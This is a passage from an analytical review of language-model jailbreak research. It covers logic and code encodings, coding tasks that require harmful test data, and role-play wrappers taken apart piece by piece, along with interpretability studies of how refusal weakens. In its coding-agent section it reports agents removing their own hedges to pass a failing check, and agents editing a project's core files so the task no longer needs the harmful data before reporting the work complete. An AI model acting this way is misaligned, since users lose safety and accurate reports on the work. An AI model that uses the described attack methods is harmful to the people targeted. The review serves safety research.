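The logical version did far better on every model, so repeated sampling can't explain the effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because average success after five attempts was 64% with GPT-4 as the judge, 81% with a Llama judge and 84% with a rule that checks for refusal phrases.

Peng and colleagues also tested AIM, the fixed role-play template that had worked on GPT-4 in 2023. They compared it with LogiBreak using the same requests, five attempts and GPT-4 as judge. AIM never succeeded on Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o mini, while LogiBreak succeeded on 48% and 63% of requests. On DeepSeek-V3, AIM succeeded on 59% and LogiBreak on 75%. AIM is only one template, so this is a narrow basis for comparison.

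When requests were written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, these three models never replied with refusal phrases. But GPT-4 rated only 2% to 31% of the requests as successful, mostly because the models failed to decode them.

### What the logical rewriting contributes

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the academic sentence in one test and restored the plain-English request in another. Averaged over five models with the Llama judge, the full prompt succeeded on 81% of requests after five attempts. Without the academic sentence, it succeeded on 70%. When the request was in plain English but the academic sentence and closing instruction remained, it succeeded on 2%.

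This is the section's strongest evidence that the form of a request affects jailbreak success. The surrounding instructions had almost no effect by themselves. Translating the request raised success by nearly 80 points, and the academic sentence added about ten.

But the experiment never removes LogiBreak's closing instruction from the logical version. Without it, a model might just explain the formula or discuss whether it is true. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a helper model rewrites harmful requests as mathematical problems. The paper calls the added instruction to give real-world examples "critical" because it leads the target model to turn an abstract solution back into practical steps. If LogiBreak's closing instruction has the same effect, the harmful answer depends on both the logic and the instruction to make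 it concrete.

Translating a request into logic also normally turns it into a statement that something is the case. Peng and colleagues translated the formulas back into English and found them very similar to the originals, scoring an average of 0.95 out of 1 on a standard automatic measure. That score can still be high when a request has become a statement, or when the translation has lost the one word that made the harm obvious.

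The researchers repeated the test in four other languages. With GPT-4 as judge, success after five attempts was 96% in Dutch, 88% in Chinese, 82% in Spanish and 53% in Japanese. With Llama as judge, Japanese ranked first at 95%. The researchers report no direct-request baseline for any of the four languages. The order of the languages is therefore too uncertain to support their explanation that success rates were high in Dutch and Spanish because of a shortage of safety examples in those languages.

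### Changing the form without changing the task

LogiBreak and CodeMimicry each change one factor. LogiBreak keeps the instructions but changes the form of the request, which raised success from 2% to 81%. In CodeMimicry, changing the instruction given with the same program raised success from 36% to 90%. The studies used different models, requests and judges, so comparing these increases doesn't show which factor is more important. The results do suggest that unfamiliar form and pressure to complete a task work much better together than either does alone.

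To measure the effect of form alone, researchers would have to change how a request is written without turning it into a different task. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary language. It compares each harmful request with four versions that keep its meaning, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and a mixture of Chinese and English, and sends the same texts to every model. None of the versions asks the model to finish a program or solve a problem, so a change in the refusal rate can't come from a new task.

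A similar test for code could compare three prompts: one that stores the question in a program and only asks the model to answer it, one that sets a completion task in plain English, and one that does both. Even CodeAttack's simplest version, which stores the whole question unchanged, combines code with a completion task by asking the model to write a function and fill in the output. If a model refuses the direct question but answers this version, the cause could be the code around the question, the completion task, or a bias towards finishing code, which Ren and colleagues suggest models acquire in training.

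## Harmful content as a required part of a programming task

Testing a safety classifier, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, requires some unsafe text. If a language model has to repair a test set with missing unsafe examples, the obvious way to finish the job is to write them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks like this in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* and found that the models usually wrote the harmful text.

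The researchers also ran versions in which the harmful text made less sense as part of the task. If programming form alone caused compliance, these versions should have worked about as well as the original. They worked much less well on GPT-5.2, but on DeepSeek-V3.2 a made-up task worked almost as well as a genuine one.

### The tasks and the main results

Each task consists of a program, a data file with missing entries and an automatic check that rejects the file until the model fills them in. Wu and colleagues use the term "internal safety collapse" for cases where a model refuses a direct request for some content but produces it when legitimate work requires it. They say this differs from a jailbreak because the prompt contains no disguise or manipulation. In the main experiments, however, the data file includes a harmful request in plain English, so the prompt still counts as a complex-scenario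 jailbreak. At least one of their published prompts also tells the model to finish without asking questions, which adds some pressure to comply.

The study's 53 tasks cover eight professional fields, including computational biology, cybersecurity and media studies. A task was included only if five open-weight models all produced the sensitive data and GPT-5.2 refused to provide the same data when asked directly. The tasks therefore show that the problem can arise in many fields, but not how often it does.

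The main measurements use three of the tasks, all from AI safety work. One tests a safety classifier, one tests a toxicity classifier, and one tests a program that finds unusual items in a dataset. The researchers ran each with 100 requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a safety failure.

The table gives each model's average over the three tasks. In the agent version, the model could read and edit files and run code, and had to work out for itself what was missing.

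| Model | Single prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 97% | 74% |

People also checked the single-prompt answers from Claude and GPT-5.2, using a stricter rule that required enough detail to act on. Their rates were 2 to 12 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, depending on the model and task, and ranged from 70% to 89%.

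The overall single-prompt average was 92%, compared with 51% for CodeChameleon and about 6% for CodeAttack on the same requests, so putting a request in code isn't enough to reach a 92% average. A story isn't enough either, since DeepInception never succeeded on Claude or GPT-5.2.

Wu and colleagues took 100 cases in which a programming task had produced harmful content and asked the models for the same data directly, without the surrounding program. The models refused 74 times. The task therefore made a large difference, but up to 26 of the 100 successes may not have needed it. The true number is probably lower, because some of those 26 answers may have been harmless.

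### A genuine task, a made-up task and an unrelated task

To test whether the fit between task and content matters, the researchers compared three conditions:

- a genuine evaluation of a safety classifier, which needs unsafe examples
- a fabricated task that looks technical but matches no real workflow
- an unrelated question-answering task, which has no particular need for harmful answers

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
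|---|---|---|
| Genuine classifier evaluation | 97% | 98% |
| Fabricated task | 43% | 94% |
| Unrelated question answering | 23% | 73% |

These rates count scores of 4 as well as 5, so they aren't directly comparable with the main results. A score of 4 means the answer contains prohibited content but doesn't quite fulfill the request. This looser rule may explain why GPT-5.2's rate is 97% here but 90% on the classifier task in the main results.

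All three conditions set a programming task, so the programming format alone can't explain why GPT-5.2's compliance fell 54 points from the genuine task to the fabricated one. If each rate is based on 100 requests, sampling error can't explain the drop either, because its 95% interval is about 44 to 64 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's four-point drop could easily be chance. A technical-looking task seems to have been almost enough to make DeepSeek-V3.2 comply, and it still complied 73% of the time when the task had nothing to do with harmful content.

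However, the two models' results for the fabricated condition are not directly comparable, because the researchers gave them different fabricated tasks, and DeepSeek's may have been more convincing. Also, none of the three conditions is a direct request, so the programming task may have contributed less to DeepSeek's high rates than it appears to have.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models comply because they recognise that the real software needs sensitive data. This is a reasonable reading of GPT-5.2's results, but the real and fabricated tasks differ in other ways too. The fabricated task relied on software that doesn't exist, which may have made the request look suspicious or made it harder for the model to work out what the missing data should look like. GPT-5.2's training covers what a real classifier expects, but the model would have to infer what an invented program does.

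The unrelated task also changes what counts as a good answer. In a question-answering dataset, a polite refusal is a sensible reply to a harmful question, so the model can finish the task without writing anything harmful. In the classifier evaluation, a refusal in place of an unsafe example makes the test fail. The comparison therefore varies both how plausible the harmful text is and whether the model needs it to succeed. To separate these, researchers could keep the classifier task but change the check to accept either a harmful example or a clearly labelled blank. If compliance stayed near 97%, plausibility would be the main cause.

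Changing the number of harmful examples in the prompt from zero to ten made no meaningful difference, so the models were inferring what the task needed rather than simply imitating examples.

### Failing to notice or feeling pressure to finish

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization could both explain the effect of task fit. A genuine task creates strong pressure to finish, but safety training may also contain few examples in which harmful text is test data. Wu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They argue that models rarely refuse because they treat the work as routine before safety comes up. In a sample of 600 responses from each of five models, Claude refused outright 5% of the time and the others less than 2%.

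The classifier task, rather than the unfamiliar form of the request, seems to account for nearly all of the failures here. GPT-5.2 failed 90% of the time when the task contained the plain request. Disguising the request lowered the failure rate to 82% with the text reversed, 78% with it in Base64 and 48% with it rephrased in the past tense. Only a fourth disguise, which uses a language model to reword the request and place it in a new context, raised the rate, to 99%. Reversed text and Base64 had worked at most 6% of the time without the task. The researchers present this as the task reviving old jailbreaks, but within the task both worked less often than the plain request.

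Pan, Wu and Yao (2026), in *SafeRedirect*, tested the pressure explanation by giving models permission to fail the task. They argue that when a check fails, the model must either write the harmful text or abandon the job, and that training to be helpful strongly favours writing it. Their system prompt tells the model that if a task requires harmful content for purposes such as testing, it should let the test fail, give a fixed refusal and leave the missing entries unfilled.

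The experiment covered seven models and the same three AI safety tasks. Without a defence, 71.2% of responses were unsafe. A general reminder to check whether a request is harmful reduced this to 55.0%, and the new instruction reduced it to 8.0%. If the models had merely failed to consider safety, the reminder should have helped more. It made no real difference on Grok 4.1 Fast, where the unsafe rate was 90.7% without the reminder and 91.3% with it.

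This is good evidence that pressure to complete the task matters, but the new instruction both relieves that pressure and describes the model's exact situation. When Pan and colleagues tested reduced versions on three models, removing the permission to fail made the instruction much less effective, and so did replacing the specific description with a general one. The models apparently needed help both to recognise the case and to stop trying to finish, so each explanation probably accounts for part of the failure.

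### When the harmful data have a legitimate use

People who build safety classifiers need unsafe examples, and a model that writes them may be doing what its developer should want. On this view, part of the 97% failure rate reflects a disagreement about policy. A company could reasonably decide that its model should write toxic sentences to help test a toxicity filter but refuse to write the same sentences for someone to post online.

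The scoring can't distinguish these cases because the researchers extracted the harmful passage from the surrounding code before GPT-4o graded it against a rubric based on OpenAI's usage policy. A hateful paragraph can therefore get a 5 whatever its purpose.

Wu and colleagues partly deal with this by counting a task only if the model refuses the same content when asked for it directly. Their result therefore shows that the model responds differently to the same content depending on how it is requested. It doesn't show that the model is wrong to comply, since context can be a good reason to treat two requests differently. They acknowledge that the boundary between collapse and acceptable professional use depends on context.

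They also consider replacing the harmful data with something safe, but harmless substitutes usually fail the automatic check, which makes the model less useful for the task. They suggest looking for borderline examples that would let a test run without including instructions anyone could follow, and have released some of these examples.

Legitimate use probably doesn't excuse most of the failures. In the classifier task, the unsafe rate was above 90% in all ten JailbreakBench categories, which include malware, fraud and physical harm as well as harassment. If refusals depended on weighing the value of test data against the danger, a model would presumably refuse to write working malware more often than an insult. The human reviewers counted an answer as unsafe only if it had enough detail to act on, and their rates were still at least 70%. Such answers can do harm outside a test set, and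 a model cannot check whether the person asking is testing a classifier.

The type of software affected what the models wrote, though. For the toxicity classifier, they mostly wrote slurs and profanity, while for the safety classifier they wrote complete answers to the harmful requests, including code. Human reviewers judged that GPT-5.2 failed on 70% of requests in the toxicity task and 86% in the safety task. The case for legitimate use is stronger for the toxicity data, since a list of slurs gives a malicious user little that is new.

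If helping with a genuine evaluation is acceptable, GPT-5.2's lower rates on the other two tasks are a move in the right direction. Its clearer failures are the 43% and 23% on those tasks, where compliance is hardest to defend because they have no real use for the harmful text. DeepSeek-V3.2's rates on the same two tasks are 94% and 73%, although the two models are almost identical on the genuine task.

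Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by scoring how much more harmful an answer is than the task requires. If a short, vague example would have passed the check but the model wrote a detailed guide, the extra detail is a failure under almost any policy.

### What this means for coding agents

A coding agent routinely reads a project's files, finds out why a test fails and edits the project until the test passes. In the agent experiments, the user only asked the model to complete the task. The harmful request was in a project file, so a filter that checked only the user's message would have missed it.

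One published log shows how a test can push an agent towards more harmful text. GPT-5.2 first wrote an unsafe example with disclaimers and opposing arguments. The safety classifier labelled it safe, so the test failed. A chatbot would have stopped after that first answer, but the agent got an error message that made its caution look like a bug. It reasoned that its hedging had weakened the example and rewrote it without the hedges.

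Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote harmful text more often as agents than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 did, although they had done so less often when given a single prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the first two models' greater programming skill. The weaker agents often misread the project or got stuck reinstalling software before they could write any harmful text. Their lower rates are not evidence of better safety training, and might rise as the models get better at programming. The link between skill and failure is tentative because only four models were tested.

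A general safety reminder may not be enough to protect an agent. With the reminder, Claude's failure rate was 23% in the single-prompt version but 92% as an agent, about the same as without it. An output classifier did better, flagging an average of 94.4% of the single-prompt responses as unsafe, but it can only catch text the model has already written. The researchers suggest checking file edits as the agent makes them. This would also flag legitimate test data, so the developer would still have to decide which projects may contain it.

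In a few responses outside the agent experiments, the model avoided the harmful text by changing the project's core files so that the task no longer needed it, then reported that it had completed the work. Such responses were rare, but if an agent did the same, a user who relied on its report might believe that a safety classifier had passed a test that was never run. Pan and colleagues' instruction at least makes the failure visible, although it also stops the model from helping people who need the data for a good reason.

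## Role-play prompts taken apart piece by piece

When a role-play wrapper works, the persona, the scenario or the response instructions could be responsible. Removing one part at a time from a complete prompt, as Huang, Yang and colleagues did, can mislead if the parts depend on each other. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested every combination of the three parts and found that they have little effect individually and much more in combination. They also measured what the wrappers change inside the models.

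The researchers used four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They wrote four wrappers that present a request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack that tests defences) or a historical case study. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used collection. For each request, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammar and output format but no harmful goal.

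Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and collection. The average refusal rate across the four wrappers fell to between 0% and 10.4%. The historical case study was the least effective wrapper, but no model refused more than 21% of the requests that used it. Qwen3 refused no requests in any wrapper.

In the Llama and Qwen tests, the plain requests came with a short system prompt and the wrapped ones did not, so the missing system prompt may have contributed to the drop in refusals. It probably made little difference, because Gemma's refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%, and neither version of its requests had a system prompt since Gemma doesn't accept them.

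The low end of the first range, 41.0%, is Gemma's refusal rate on HarmBench as measured by a rule that looks for refusal phrases. A later test on about half of the requests used a language model as the judge, and Gemma's refusal rate for plain requests was 67.4% on HarmBench and 98.8% on AdvBench. The rule probably missed many of Gemma's refusals. If so, the wrappers affected Gemma more than the first figures suggest.

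### All eight combinations

That later test kept the system prompt the same and covered every combination of parts. The persona comes before the request and gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario introduces the request as an event in the story. The closing instructions set the task, the rules and the format of the answer.

The judge sorted responses into refusals, harmful compliance and everything else, such as safe discussion or answers too vague to help anyone. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

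| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

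No single part raised harmful compliance by more than 13 percentage points, but any two together raised it to at least 50%. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

The last figure, 12.4, makes the persona look unimportant, partly because the persona was added last, when harmful compliance was already high. In the three-model averages, adding it to only the scenario raised harmful compliance by 31 points, and adding it to only the instructions raised it by about 25. Averaged over all six orders in which the three parts can be added, the instructions account for 27 of the 66 points between no wrapper and the complete one, the scenario for 24 and the persona for 15. The persona still contributes least,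 but by a smaller margin than the 12.4 suggests.

A persona's effect also depends on which persona it is. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles such as a mother or a judge. On a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, the share of unsafe answers from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also has role-based critics revise the answers, so the role itself may account for only part of the drop. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that taking on a role weakens refusal in general.

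The closing instructions affect what the model answers as well as whether it refuses. The models refused about 24% of requests whether the prompt combined a persona with a scenario or a scenario with instructions, but harmful compliance was 51% with the persona and 66% with the instructions. The instructions ask for concrete detail, which makes a vague answer less likely. LogiBreak's closing request for a concrete plan may have had a similar effect.

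Competing objectives explain part of this well, because the request stays in plain English and the instructions add pressure to complete a task. They less obviously explain the 50% with only a persona and a scenario. Those parts also assign work, but a military briefing may be a context that few refusal examples covered. The wrappers change both the task pressure and the context, so the eight combinations can't separate the two explanations.

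### Doubtful labels and harmless requests

The confidence intervals for these effects are narrow, about two points either side, but they don't account for errors in the judge's labels. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 labels as uncertain, and 8,001 of those were labels of harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the effects could move if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable way. The scenario's effect could then be as low as 10 points, the instructions' effect as low as 18, and the persona's anywhere from −27 to +46. Such a pattern of errors is very unlikely, but no person checked a representative sample of the labels, so the true error rate is unknown.

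A bigger doubt comes from a separate set of runs, in which the researchers put benign AdvBench counterparts into the military and red-team wrappers without the persona. The judge labelled 32% to 43% of the responses as harmful compliance, depending on the model. These wrappers include a request for an adversary's methods whatever the original request is, so they may draw out harmful material by themselves. The judge, which was given the original request but not the wrapper, may also have misclassified defensive advice as help with an attack. Chowdhury and colleagues say they can't tell which happened.

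Either way, the harmful compliance rates probably overstate how often the models answered the actual request. The drop in refusals doesn't have this problem, and it was uneven in the same way, so the overstatement seems unlikely to explain why two parts had so much more effect than one.

### The difference between harmful and benign requests inside the model

The paired requests also let the researchers look for the point at which the wrapper takes effect. They took each model's activations for the harmful requests, averaged them, and subtracted the average for the benign counterparts. Call this difference r when the requests have no wrapper and d when they are inside one. The score is

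(d · r) ÷ (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The score tells us how much of the original difference survives in its original direction. It is 1 if the wrapper leaves that part of the difference at full strength and 0 if nothing remains of it.

The same score can be written as

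(length of d ÷ length of r) × cosine of the angle between them

so it falls if the difference shrinks or if it turns in another direction. For Llama on AdvBench, the difference at the request kept 99% of its length with a cosine of 0.81, which gives a score of about 0.80. At the start of the answer it kept 29% of its length with a cosine of 0.47, for a score of about 0.14.

"The start of the answer" here means the few tokens that mark the beginning of the model's turn, the last ones it processes before writing. The researchers took the requests that each model refused without the wrapper and split them by whether the model still refused them with it. The table gives the AdvBench scores in the last quarter of the models' layers.

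| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the request, refusal kept | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The scores at the request are high and almost the same whether or not the model refused. The scores at the start of the answer are low, and lower still when the model no longer refused. The pattern was the same on HarmBench. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation", meaning that information about harm is present at the request but has less influence by the time the answer begins.

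The high scores at the request are weaker evidence than they look. A harmful request and its benign counterpart contain different words, so the activations at those words would differ even if the model did not represent harm. These models also process text left to right, so instructions placed after the request can't change the activations at the request.

The low scores at the start of the answer are also partly to be expected. Without a wrapper, the model is about to refuse one request and answer the other, and that contrast is probably much of what r measures there. If the wrapper gets the model to answer both requests, the contrast has to shrink. More surprisingly, the score was only about 0.3 even when the model still refused. The wrappers therefore seem to weaken this signal in general, though the model sometimes refuses anyway.

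Few refusals survived for comparison. Llama kept only four on AdvBench inside the academic wrapper, and Qwen3 kept none in any wrapper, so it isn't in the table. But the gap between lost and kept refusals remained when the researchers dropped every group with fewer than 20 surviving refusals and measured all groups against a common r.

The same pattern appeared in the four wrappers the researchers wrote and in role-play prompts they generated automatically. They generated three candidate prompts for each of 50 AdvBench requests, and at least one candidate worked on 46% to 62% of the requests, depending on the model. For the successful prompts, scores were around 0.9 at the request and below 0.1 at the start of the answer.

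Model size may matter more. Llama 3.1 70B still refused 65% of AdvBench requests inside the red-team wrapper, while the 8B version refused 8.5%. The wrapper also worked on the larger model, but much less often, raising its harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%.

### Putting refusal back

These measurements can't show whether the weakened signal causes the model to comply. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. With the best layer and strength for each wrapper, adding back the missing part of the difference restored every lost refusal in Llama on AdvBench. Removing the original difference from plain harmful requests eliminated refusals for up to 96.8% of them.

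Those figures come from the best of many settings, and the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had used to build them. The first edit also sometimes failed. With Qwen3, it restored nearly all refusals inside the red-team wrapper but almost none inside the military one.

A stricter test calculated the average change that one part of the wrapper makes to the activations in one group of requests, then reversed that change in 258 others. The table shows the effect of reversing the scenario's change in prompts that contained the scenario and closing instructions but no persona. The figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

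| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The more an edit reduced harmful compliance, the more it made the model refuse benign requests. In Gemma, the edit seems to have made the model refuse almost everything. This shows that these activations control refusal, but it doesn't show that the edit restored a lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

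Llama's results differed greatly between neighbouring layers, which the average doesn't show. The edit was fairly selective at one layer, where it cut harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points, depending on the wrapper, and barely changed refusals of benign requests. At the next layer, it cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised benign refusals by about 66 points.

It is also hard to tell how much the edit harms answers to benign requests, because the wrapper had already ruined many of them. Before any edit, the judge marked 82% of Gemma's answers to benign requests in the military wrapper as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant and only 9% as useful. After the edit, Gemma refused nearly all of these requests, yet the share of useful answers rose to more than 40% because many refusals included safe advice.

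The researchers looked for the smallest part of Llama responsible for the effect, focusing on attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one layer, they replaced the output of three heads with what it would have been without the scenario. Harmful compliance on the 258 requests fell by 56 points, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. That small rise is limited evidence that this change was much more selective, because only 14% of the benign answers had been useful before it.

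The closing instructions acted mainly through other components in earlier layers, so the scenario and the instructions probably don't share a single mechanism. Inserting the three heads' scenario output into a prompt without the scenario also had a weaker effect than the reverse edit, raising harmful compliance by only 20 points.

It is unclear what the three heads respond to. On a small set of requests, Llama always refused when the scenario text asked it to explain how to carry out the activity, but complied with 53% to 81% when the text asked it to analyse the same activity. Swapping the heads' output between the two versions moved the results in the expected direction. But swaps between two wordings of the analysis version also changed the results, by up to 25 points, so the heads may respond to details of wording as much as to whether the text asks for instructions or analysis.

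### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that models can recognise harm and still comply, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. The first appears at the request and the second in the tokens after it, roughly the two places that Chowdhury and colleagues compared.

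*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports adding each direction to the activations for harmless requests to show that the two have different effects. The harmfulness direction made models treat the requests as harmful, while the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the requests harmful. One test asked the model a question about the request that it had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Recognising harm and refusing called for opposite answers, so the test could distinguish a model that judged a request harmful from one that was only refusing.

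A model can also refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. They suggest using this signal to detect unsafe prompts, since it seems harder to disturb than the decision to refuse.

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, studied role-play jailbreaks and found that models sometimes complied even when they had identified the safety risk in their written reasoning. They compare this to moral disengagement, the psychological term for how people excuse themselves from their own standards. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of what produced an answer, so it can't establish the cause.

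Failure to detect harm is therefore a poor explanation for at least some role-play jailbreaks. This rules out the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which the framing makes the request unrecognisable, but not a version in which the model detects the harm and has never learned to refuse in that setting. Competing objectives would produce the same internal pattern, because the model would still detect the harm but the objective of staying in character would outweigh it.

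Other jailbreaks may work differently. *HARC* (2026) also finds that harmfulness and refusal are separable directions. It reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction and others the harmfulness direction, and that different classes of attack fall in different regions when plotted along both directions. An attack that hides the request could prevent the model from recognising harm, while a role-play wrapper could leave that recognition intact and weaken the refusal.

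In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) report results that appear to conflict with this but are compatible with a harmfulness signal that is strong at the request and fades before the answer. They tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four older chat models and found that most successful ones, including role-play prompts, noticeably reduced the signal. They measured it at the last token of the user's message, where other researchers have found signs of the decision to refuse. When they repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over the whole message, the reductions were smaller in three of the four models.

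How much a method reduced the signal also didn't predict how often it worked. Hiding the request among several poems reduced the signal more than almost any other method but worked only 30% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The Evil Confidant role-play prompt reduced it much less on Qwen1.5 14B but worked 97% of the time.

### One weakness or many

If all jailbreaks weaken refusal in the same way, training a model against a few of them could protect it against the rest. Ball and colleagues found some support for the idea that jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each kind of jailbreak, they calculated the average change it makes to the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model responded to other kinds of jailbreak that had worked before. On average, no more than 14% of these still succeeded, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random change of the same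 size. Subtracting the change from a role-play prompt could even stop jailbreaks made of meaningless strings of characters.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts on each of five open-weight models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether a jailbreak will work. The probes were right at least 70% of the time for methods seen in training, and over 80% on three of the models. For a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

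Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. A simpler explanation could account for some of this. The methods had very different success rates, so a probe could do well just by recognising which method a prompt used, which wouldn't help with an unfamiliar method. But the probes did pick up something that affects behaviour. When the researchers used them to adjust the activations for plain harmful requests, the best adjustments nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers.

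The most successful method also varied by model. It was a developer-mode prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a request for a Wikipedia article on Gemma 7B, and the AIM role-play prompt on Ministral 8B. AIM succeeded more than 90% of the time on Ministral, while no method succeeded more than 14% of the time on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Both findings could be true. Jailbreaks may reach the point of decision by different routes but have a similar effect there. Subtracting any jailbreak's effect at that point would then restore refusal, even though the features that predict success earlier differ between methods. The edits by Chowdhury and colleagues suggest the less encouraging possibility that such a subtraction mostly pushes the model towards refusing whatever it reads. Kirch and colleagues also point out that a shared feature might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

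The probe result is probably more relevant to someone training a model. Training has to work on prompts as they arrive, and a model that has learned to refuse one family of prompts may rely on features that the next family lacks.

### Scenarios chosen from inside a model

If models have their own weak points, scenarios that target those weak points should work better than arbitrary ones. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* tests this on three open-weight models. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into 65,536 simpler "concepts". They artificially switched on each concept while the model read harmful requests and measured the effect on an internal refusal score. They then had a language model turn the concepts that lowered the score most into written scenarios, and added these to six existing attacks.

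Scenarios chosen using the model's internals produced their largest average gain, 18.2 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on one of two benchmarks. Arbitrary scenarios written by a language model produced a gain of 12.9 points in the same test, so choosing them this way added only about five points. Much of Llama's gain came from a single attack, DeepInception, where the chosen scenarios added 51 points and the arbitrary ones 48.

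The next table gives average success across all three models, both benchmarks and all six attacks. The first two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Scenarios added to the attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.7% |
| Arbitrary | 69.4% |
| From concepts that raise the refusal score | 68.0% |
| From concepts with almost no effect on it | 69.4% |
| From concepts that lower it most | 72.6% |

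More than half of the eight-point gain came from adding any scenario at all. Even scenarios built from concepts that should have made the models refuse more worked better than no scenario. The refusal score helps find effective scenarios, but it accounts for only about three points of the gain.

The researchers also searched for scenarios by trial and error. They had a language model write 512, tried them on the target model and kept the ones that worked best. On Llama, these scored within about a point of the scenarios chosen using the model's internals on both benchmarks, but the internal method needed about 94% less computing.

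In a smaller test, the researchers calculated the average change that each of several familiar framings makes to Llama's activations, then added that change to plain requests. The refusal score fell from 9.4 to −2.4 for a play with a villain, to 4.2 for completing Python code and to 8.1 for a Wikipedia article. This suggests that fiction affects refusal more strongly than code does in this model. However, the paper lists only framings that lowered the score, and the researchers did not check whether the model then gave a harmful answer.

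Combining scenarios also helped, as combining parts of a wrapper did for Chowdhury and colleagues. Some pairs of concepts lowered the refusal score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In all six combinations of model and attack, scenarios built from such pairs had first-attempt success rates 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative.

The three models' weak spots came from different kinds of text. For Ministral, 96 of the 100 strongest scenarios came from concepts that respond mainly to computer code. For Qwen3.5 9B, 86 came from concepts that respond mainly to ordinary web pages, and Llama's were more mixed. A test that uses only code framings, or only stories, could therefore make one of these models look safer than another just because it misses that model's weak spots.

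On the commercial models GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, arbitrary scenarios no longer helped and instead lowered the success of both tested attacks by 6.5 to 27 points. Scenarios taken from Ministral helped against GPT-5, but those taken from Llama and Qwen did not. On these commercial models, a scenario is as likely to hinder an attack as to help it, unless it happens to match a weakness.

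## Reasoning models and more capable models

A more capable model can carry out a complicated framing that would confuse a weaker one, but it may also be better at recognising the framing as a jailbreak. It helps to treat the success rate as a product:

success rate = u × c

Here u is the share of requests for which the model understands the framed task well enough to answer the request inside it, and c is the share of those requests it complies with. Greater capability raises u and may lower c, but c also depends on how developers trained the model to refuse.

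### Framings that weaker models can't follow

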